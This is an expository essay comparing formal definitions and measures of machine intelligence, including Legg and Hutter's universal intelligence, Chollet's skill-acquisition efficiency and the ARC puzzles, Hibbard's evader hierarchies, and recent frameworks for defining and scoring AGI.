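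Legg and Hutter's definition offers a good answer to the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway. The definition is instrumental, but it also requires success "in a wide range of environments", which AlphaGo doesn't have. Müller and Cannon are right that a chess or Go program doesn't become dangerous just by playing better, but an agent with a high Υ would have much broader abilities.

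Häggström's reply is less conclusive about whether a machine would keep its goal, because it assumes that the machine judges everything by that goal. Humans often don't judge everything by their goals, which he attributes to our confusion about what we want. He also leaves open moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If understanding such truths were enough to motivate anyone, a superintelligent machine might give up a harmful goal. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, answering that a machine might be excellent at planning yet lack whatever ability it needs to grasp moral truths fully.

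Υ can't settle this disagreement, because the task is always to collect reward. An agent that decided on reflection that something else mattered more would get a lower score. The formula contains no information about whether capable machines tend to change their goals in this way, which depends on how real systems develop.

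## What do rival formal definitions measure instead?

Υ measures the reward an agent collects, not how the agent acquired its ability. If two programs play chess equally well, one that learned the game in a week gets no more credit than one whose programmers spent ten years on it. Rival definitions measure, for example, how efficiently an agent learns or how hard a pattern it can eventually predict.

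### Why Chollet thinks skill can be bought

The best-known rival definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task without making it more intelligent.

Developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge or by adding data. An engineer builds in knowledge by, for example, solving an IQ question and writing the solution into the program. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless outside the situations the data cover. His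 real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have used some general ability to learn the game.

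This objection is stronger against tests than against Υ, since no developer can prepare an agent for every computable environment. But it still partly applies to Υ, because a large enough table of AIXI's moves would get a nearly perfect score without learning anything.

Chollet also rejects a single scale for all agents. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, much as human bodies are fit for only a tiny part of the universe. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He therefore ties every measurement to a chosen scope of tasks, and for now he considers human tasks the only sensible choice.

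### Efficiency as a formula

Chollet separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a task. If a company trains a network to play a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. During training, the system sees situations from the task and gets feedback. The final skill program then faces new situations on its own.

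The formula compares three quantities. Each is a fraction of the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution, meaning the shortest skill program that does well enough on the new situations:

- Priors (P) are the part of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that is new to the system, added up over all the training steps.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the part of the solution that is still missing if one has both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

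The system's intelligence is then an average over the tasks in the scope:

I = average of [ ω θ Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill level the task requires, and ω is the value the examiner places on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that reaches that level only some of the time scores lower.

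Suppose a solution takes 100 bits, of which the initial system supplies 20 and training supplies 80. P is then 0.2 and E is 0.8. If the initial system and the shortest program that fits the training situations together still lack 50 bits of the solution, GD is 0.5. With ω and θ both set to 1, the task adds 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. A learner that has to receive every piece of information twice has an E of 1.6, so the task adds only 0.28. For a system that starts with the whole solution, the task adds nothing because GD is zero.

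GD is the most unusual part because it does not reward finding the simplest rule that fits. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 is labeled false and the point 0.15 is labeled true. The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the next point, −0.1, is true, that rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than compressing past data.

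The example depends on how the tester labels the third point. If −0.1 were labelled false, the short rule would be right and the longer program wrong. The C-test accepts only series that continue according to their simplest explanation. Under Chollet's definition, every such series has a generalisation difficulty of about zero, so solving all of them would show hardly any intelligence.

Like Υ, Chollet's formula is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. He adds that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He doesn't present his definition as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

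### What happened to the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of small coloured grids in which some rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has three tries to produce its partner exactly. Solving the puzzles requires only knowledge that Chollet believes people have more or less from birth, such as how objects behave and how to count. Each puzzle is unique, and he kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

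An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It includes none of the formula's three quantities, so it measures efficiency only indirectly. If the puzzles are really new and there are few examples, a system that solves them must have generalised.

ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 also consists of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than the baseline set by people playing for the first time.

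Leading models now have nearly perfect scores on all three versions. The table's last column comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the other columns come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
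| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Scores rose fastest on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues give the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar settings greatly helped an earlier model. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison. If so, some of the low scores must have reflected the testing software as much as the models.

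The results count against part of Chollet's case, because in 2019 he compared deep learning systems to his table of stored situations, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and such a table couldn't learn an unfamiliar game faster than a person. Actions in a new game roughly measure the experience term in his formula, and by that standard the model learns more efficiently than most people.

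The results don't settle how intelligent the model is by Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured its priors. A model trained on enormous amounts of text starts with far more knowledge than a newborn child, and Chollet had said that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it. The test was therefore more informative while models failed it. A system that knows more than a person and still can't solve a puzzle is the less efficient learner, but if it succeeds, it may or may not be the more efficient one. A small model's result may be closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition.

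Researchers often use cost as a substitute for Chollet's measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet. But his formula counts information, not money. He lists computing time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one could add.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different concern that ARC measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The move from grids to games partly addresses this concern, since the same models do well on both. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

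### Goertzel's relevant environments

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had objected to Υ's universal scope nine years before Chollet, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a definition that suited people and practical machines, which are general in some ways and specialised in others. His "pragmatic general intelligence" keeps the weighted sum but replaces the simplicity weights:

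Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

The weight ν(μ) expresses how relevant environment μ is, and γ(g, μ) expresses how relevant goal g is in that environment. V measures how well agent π achieves the goal there. Someone evaluating household robots could give most of the weight to kitchens and to goals such as washing up, and almost none to binary strings.

Goertzel's second definition, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", divides each value by the computing resources the agent used. Like Perrier's watts per unit of intelligence, this measure favours weak agents that use very few resources. But Goertzel gives both definitions, so an examiner can report ability and efficiency separately.

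He also proposes a measure of breadth, based on how evenly an agent's success is spread over different contexts. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits, and one that does equally well in eight has 3 bits. This distinguishes Deep Blue from a mediocre generalist even if the two have the same total score. But the examiner chooses the weights in these definitions, so someone who considered only chess relevant could still rank Deep Blue highest.

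### Hibbard's ladder of opponents

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) defines intelligence without using averages. The agent plays the predictor in matching pennies against evaders, which Hibbard groups into numbered classes by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. Each class contains the one before. The agent's intelligence is the number of the highest class in which it learns to predict every evader. It has learned to predict an evader if, after some round, it never guesses wrong again.

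Early mistakes don't count, so a predictor with enough computing time can win by ruling out programs. It lists the programs in a class, finds the first one that fits the history, and guesses that program's next move. Each wrong guess rules out at least one program, so after a finite number of mistakes the predictor reaches a program that is never wrong.

No predictor can beat every evader, because an evader can run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. That evader needs only a little more computing time than the predictor, so a predictor's computing time limits how intelligent it can be by this measure.

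In his 2008 paper, Hibbard saw a case for judging an agent by its eventual performance, since it needs time to learn a new environment, but also for counting its speed, since learning quickly is part of intelligence. The 2011 paper includes a version for finite machines that also counts the steps an agent needs to pass its highest class.

In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard revised Hibbard's hierarchy. They still judged a predictor by how fast its opponents' computing time can grow, but considered his numbering of the classes somewhat arbitrary. The numbers come from a list of functions, and a predictor's score is the number of functions before the first one that grows too fast for it. Moving that function from fourth to 301st on the list can raise the same predictor's score from 3 to 300.

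They therefore tried other ways to compare growth. One is big-O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows. It ignores constant factors, so n² and 5n² count as the same. This removes the arbitrary list, but the result is no longer a single number, and some pairs of predictors can't be ranked.

### An election among environments

Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, which treats environments as voters, gives up numbers too. Simple majority voting wouldn't work, because it can go round in a circle. Suppose three environments rank three agents like this:

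| Environment | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A beats agent B in two of three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so none of them is the most intelligent.

An ultrafilter prevents this by fixing in advance which sets of environments are winning. Exactly one of any set and its complement is winning, and the overlap of two winning sets is also winning. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on the overlap, which is winning too, so A beats C overall.

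With finitely many environments, these rules always let a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander avoids this by using infinitely many environments and a free ultrafilter, so no finite set of environments can decide a comparison on its own.

The method is less helpful when each agent does better than the other in infinitely many environments. If one agent does better in all the even-numbered environments and the other in all the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank the first higher and others the second, so choosing an ultrafilter is as arbitrary as choosing a reference machine.

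### Three agents, three rankings

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Three evaders, A, B and C, have shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k). A and B belong to Hibbard's first class, and C appears only in the second.

A well-trained specialist already knows A and B and predicts them perfectly from the first round, but it always guesses wrong against C. A fast learner starts out knowing none of the games. It gets the first round of each game wrong and every later round right, so it earns 0.5 per game. A second learner in the table is identical except that it never predicts B correctly. For Chollet's measure, we assume that each game a learner masters contributes 0.5, as in the earlier example, and that all three games count equally.

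| Agent | Υ | Chollet | Hibbard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast learner | 0.203 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Learner with a blind spot | 0.141 | 0.33 | 0 |

The specialist comes first under Υ because it plays the two heavily weighted games perfectly from the start. It comes last under Chollet's measure because it learns nothing during the test. It comes second under Hibbard's measure because a single failure in the easiest class reduces the score of the learner with the blind spot to zero.

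Υ can rank the first two agents in the opposite order if the games give rewards differently. If each game instead gave 0.01 for every correct guess over 100 rounds, the fast learner's one mistake would lower its total only slightly, and it would score 0.402 to the specialist's 0.375.

These definitions agree on the facts. The specialist would be the better choice for someone who needed to beat A and B tomorrow, and the fast learner would be better for someone who didn't know what they would face.

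### Can one choose between definitions?

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo looks for a rational way to choose. He borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used them to clarify the concept of probability:

- Similarity: the definition should fit most cases in which people already use the word.
- Exactness: its terms should be precise, and here they should mean the same for people and machines.
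- Fruitfulness: it should lead to general laws, which Chen checks by asking whether one can test it and whether the results carry over to the real world.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Similarity need not be perfect. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists were right to replace that usage with a more fruitful concept. But Chen rejects any definition that does badly on even one criterion.

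Chen considers six kinds of definition and groups Legg and Hutter's with Wang's, as definitions based on adapting to an environment. In a survey of researchers and engineers that he cites, 56% agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the eight others. Chen finds such definitions very simple and potentially exact, but too broad. Viruses that infect several species and tardigrades that survive freezing also cope with many environments, but few people would call them intelligent. He adds that the definitions neglect planning for the future, and that nobody can test an agent in every environment.

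The last objection is sound, and the history of AIQ and the anytime test supports it. The others apply more to the word "adaptation" than to Υ. A tardigrade survives freezing because of its body chemistry, not its choice of actions, and Υ would give it a low score without requiring a judgment about whether it is intelligent at all. Planning does count in Υ, as the playground slide example showed.

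Chen's proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. He added the second part because definitions based on prediction alone don't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He distinguishes spontaneous from reactive predictions, and argues that the framework accounts for creativity, learning and planning.

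The second part reintroduces a problem that Chen himself finds in definitions based on reward. A person may play a puzzle game for fun and accept a lower score, while a machine plays only for points, so their scores don't measure the same thing. An examiner must decide what counts as a benefit to each before measuring how much each benefits from its predictions.

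## How has the definition shaped ideas of artificial general intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's informal definition has influenced the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more than their formula has. Researchers who define AGI still require a system to succeed at a wide range of tasks, and most judge it by its behavior rather than its inner workings. But they usually compare it with people instead of summing its performance over all computable environments, and they rarely try to calculate Υ.

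The emphasis on generality is older than the measure. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which describes systems that can solve many kinds of problems, including ones they didn't know about when they were created. The measure's influence is easiest to trace through Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote three of its papers on AGI.

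### The return of the human reference group

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compares nine definitions of AGI. One, which it attributes to Legg and Goertzel, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. They address the second question by defining levels of performance. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT one level below Competent.

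The Levels of AGI framework, proposed by Morris and colleagues, resembles Υ in defining intelligence by capabilities and not processes, so a system needn't think as people do or be conscious. But Υ is a weighted sum, so an excellent result in one environment can make up for a poor one elsewhere. Under the Levels of AGI framework, a system that plays brilliant chess isn't a Competent AGI if it falls below the median for skilled adults on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues also want tests to use tasks that people value, whereas Υ gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest programs, whether or not people value them.

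Burnell and colleagues drop the single rating too. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

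This is still more of a plan than a test. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

Comparing machines with people makes the results easy to understand, but it brings back the dependence on a reference group that Legg and Hutter tried to avoid. A system that drafts contracts better than 60% of adults with a secondary education may still be worse than nearly every lawyer, in which case it would be above the median by the 2026 standard but far below it by the 2023 one. Comparison with people also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and leave such abilities to later versions of their list. Υ does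 not depend on a list of abilities, because any ability that helps an agent earn reward raises its score.

### A scale that nobody can read

Legg and Hutter's formula reappears in *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues need a way to talk about machines beyond the human range. They use three terms:

- AGI means roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means doing better than large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.
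- Universal AI means AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score.

They make the term ASI more concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform them, perhaps working ten times as fast. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology prevents them from building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

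Genewein and colleagues place all three on one continuous scale, so they see no need to fix the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin. They say that their use of the score "is not literal". Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Some algorithms approximate AIXI better as they get more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues also accept that the average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant one for useful machines. Restricting the tasks to those of human interest would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A softer option is to give those tasks more weight by choosing a different reference machine.

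The scale supports the claim that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show how far apart AGI and ASI are. Genewein and colleagues want AGI and ASI to have significantly different scores, but success on complex problems adds so little to Υ that the scores could be almost the same. These definitions therefore rely almost entirely on comparisons with people, and Υ adds only the idea of a direction and an endpoint.

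Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to argue that current methods could achieve a lot. Training a large model to predict internet text resembles Solomonoff's universal prediction with limited resources, and adding planning would bring the model closer to AIXI's design. They call these arguments incomplete and concede that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

### An AGI score out of 100

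*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. The test borrows its structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate.

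| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so the totals are most useful for showing how the method works. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information from its experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving a model a very long context (the text it can take into account at once), but that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of work.

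Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. Adding up the domain scores is another choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves 9 points towards general intelligence for being fast. GPT-5 would get zero if the ten domain scores were instead multiplied together and the tenth root taken.

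Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree and recommend reporting the whole profile. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, a limit that an average can't represent, and warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition doesn't state whether a system must act on its own or whether performing well when prompted is enough.

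Other definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is practical, and it favours paid tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. They add that a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons, so they would ask whether a system could do the work, not whether it has been allowed to. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered a simpler criterion, $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also make billions.

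A system can meet one kind of definition and fail another. Software that automated most office jobs but couldn't follow a film might satisfy an economic definition, but it would lose points under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The economic definition is more useful for forecasts about jobs, but it is a poor guide to whether a machine would cope with tasks outside the present economy.

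### The choices behind a benchmark index

Companies and journalists often compare models by an index that combines several benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good example because its testers change its contents openly. Version 4.0, since replaced, averaged ten benchmarks. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the testers replaced three tests that the leading models had largely mastered with less familiar ones covering economically useful work, recalling facts without guessing, and reasoning through problems.

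Replacing easy tests keeps the index informative, but it means a score of 50 on one version isn't comparable with 50 on another. Scores also depend on how much weight each test gets. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led the index by 3 points. It came first on five of the headline tests and second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three.

Such a lead can disappear when the tests are weighted differently. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on each of five tests, loses by 7 on each of three, and ties on two. With equal weights, A leads by 2.9 points on average. If the three tests that B wins count three times as much as the others, B leads by 0.8. Someone who mostly needed the skills in those three tests would have good reason to prefer the second set of weights.

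Legg and Hutter included every computable environment so that they didn't have to pick tests one by one. They still had to weight the environments, and the reference machine determines those weights. People who build an index must also choose weights, but their choices are easy to see and argue about.

### From program length to levels of demand

Hernández-Orallo, who had worked on the C-test and the anytime test, later took a different approach to evaluating language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales that start at 0 and have no upper limit. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual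 a question is and how long it takes. Written instructions for each scale describe levels 0 to 4 and a top level for anything higher, with examples of each.

The language model GPT-4o applied these instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level.

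Unlike an average score, this measure does not change when a test includes more hard questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the model would still succeed equally often at each level of difficulty.

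The method can also explain why benchmarks disagree. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in the version that *Nature* published, discuss a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, whose abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. Four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning give it very different results:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | What it demands |
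|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning, with typical levels of 2, 1 and 0 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but similar demands otherwise |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at levels around 4 and sometimes 5 |

A reader could conclude that the model reasons well from the first row alone, or that it can't reason from the last. Across the 15 models, larger ones had more knowledge, while training to reason step by step mainly improved reasoning, learning and, more surprisingly, understanding of other minds. The ratings also predicted which individual questions a model would get right. On tasks and benchmarks outside the data used to build the predictor, they did better than methods that used the question text directly.

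These scales keep the aim of the C-test, since a question's difficulty doesn't depend on how many people or programs fail it. The scale for length also resembles Levin complexity, because it uses the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. But a written description of each level replaces the shortest program, so nobody has to search through trillions of programs, and the method works for questions about medicine or history. However, the levels depend on human ideas of what makes a task demanding, and the first version covers only text. The results are good evidence that the scales are useful for the kinds of questions people ask language models, and much weaker evidence about an arbitrary agent.

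Researchers also disagree about which abilities to measure. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues make those two domains a fifth of their AGI score.

### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the idea of general intelligence that all these definitions share. He called it "complete BS" in a webcast quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025). He argued that people seem general to themselves because they can think only of problems they can grasp, and gave chess as an example of something people are bad at. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, he and his colleagues added in a 2026 paper that even under ideal conditions, the human brain covers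 only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he thinks brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable if given enough time, memory and data.

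LeCun's fraction is weaker evidence of narrowness than it sounds, because it counts all problems equally. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign yes or no to the strings of 20 bits, and nearly all of them follow no rule much shorter than a list of the answers. After seeing half the answers to such a problem, a person or AIXI can only guess the rest. Failing at these problems doesn't show narrowness, because they contain no pattern to learn.

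Hassabis's reply is also incomplete, because an ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too. With the right program and enough time and memory, it could learn whatever a brain can, but an empty laptop isn't intelligent. Intelligence depends on how well a system learns with the time and data it actually has, and people are very uneven in this, as Chollet had also argued. Other critics of LeCun claim more modestly that people are generalists compared with a calculator, even if other animals or machines beat them at particular tasks. Υ is compatible with this view because it treats generality as a matter of degree.

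LeCun and his colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and could also do tasks that they can't. They care less about a list of skills than about how fast a system learns new ones, which is closer to Chollet's definition than to Υ. The problem of weights remains, because somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

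### The learner or what it has learned?

A language model is trained for months before people use it, and afterward its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with the whole procedure that produces a language model and count rewards from the start of learning. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one should first give AIXI the same training data.

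Suppose the first question in an environment is what the capital of France is. A trained model answers correctly because its training data covered France, while AIXI has observed nothing yet and can only guess. This doesn't make the model a better learner than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues expect a specialised system to beat AIXI on some sets of benchmarks, but they say AIXI must eventually win as the range of tasks grows, provided it has seen the same data.

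The formula for Υ doesn't specify whether to test an untrained learner or a finished model. Both count as agents, and their scores can be very different. In an environment that offers 60% of its total reward in the first 1,000 cycles, a learner that needs those cycles for practice can earn at most 0.4. If the test starts after the practice, the same learner can earn 1. The score includes the effect of mistakes made during the test, but not the amount of training that came before it.

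A fixed model can still learn from the text in its context, but the context has limited room. If it covers the last 1,000 cycles, and an environment reveals a password in cycle 1 and asks for it in cycle 2,000, the model cannot know the answer. It has the same problem as the one-step learner in Legg and Hutter's examples, only with a longer memory. Software that lets the model keep notes would solve this, but the score would then measure the model and the software together. Burnell and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend testing the complete system, though they compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

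Which score is more useful depends on the question. A hospital buying a system needs to know how well the finished product handles the hospital's cases, and how much training it took makes no difference to patients. Someone forecasting how quickly AI will master a new field with little training data needs to know how well the underlying procedure learns. Chollet's objection to measuring skill suggests that high scores for finished models are weaker evidence of that.

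Learning also matters for deciding whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues make the ability to learn new tasks a condition of generality, and Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should retain what it learns over time. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the practical limitations of today's models. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called these models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.
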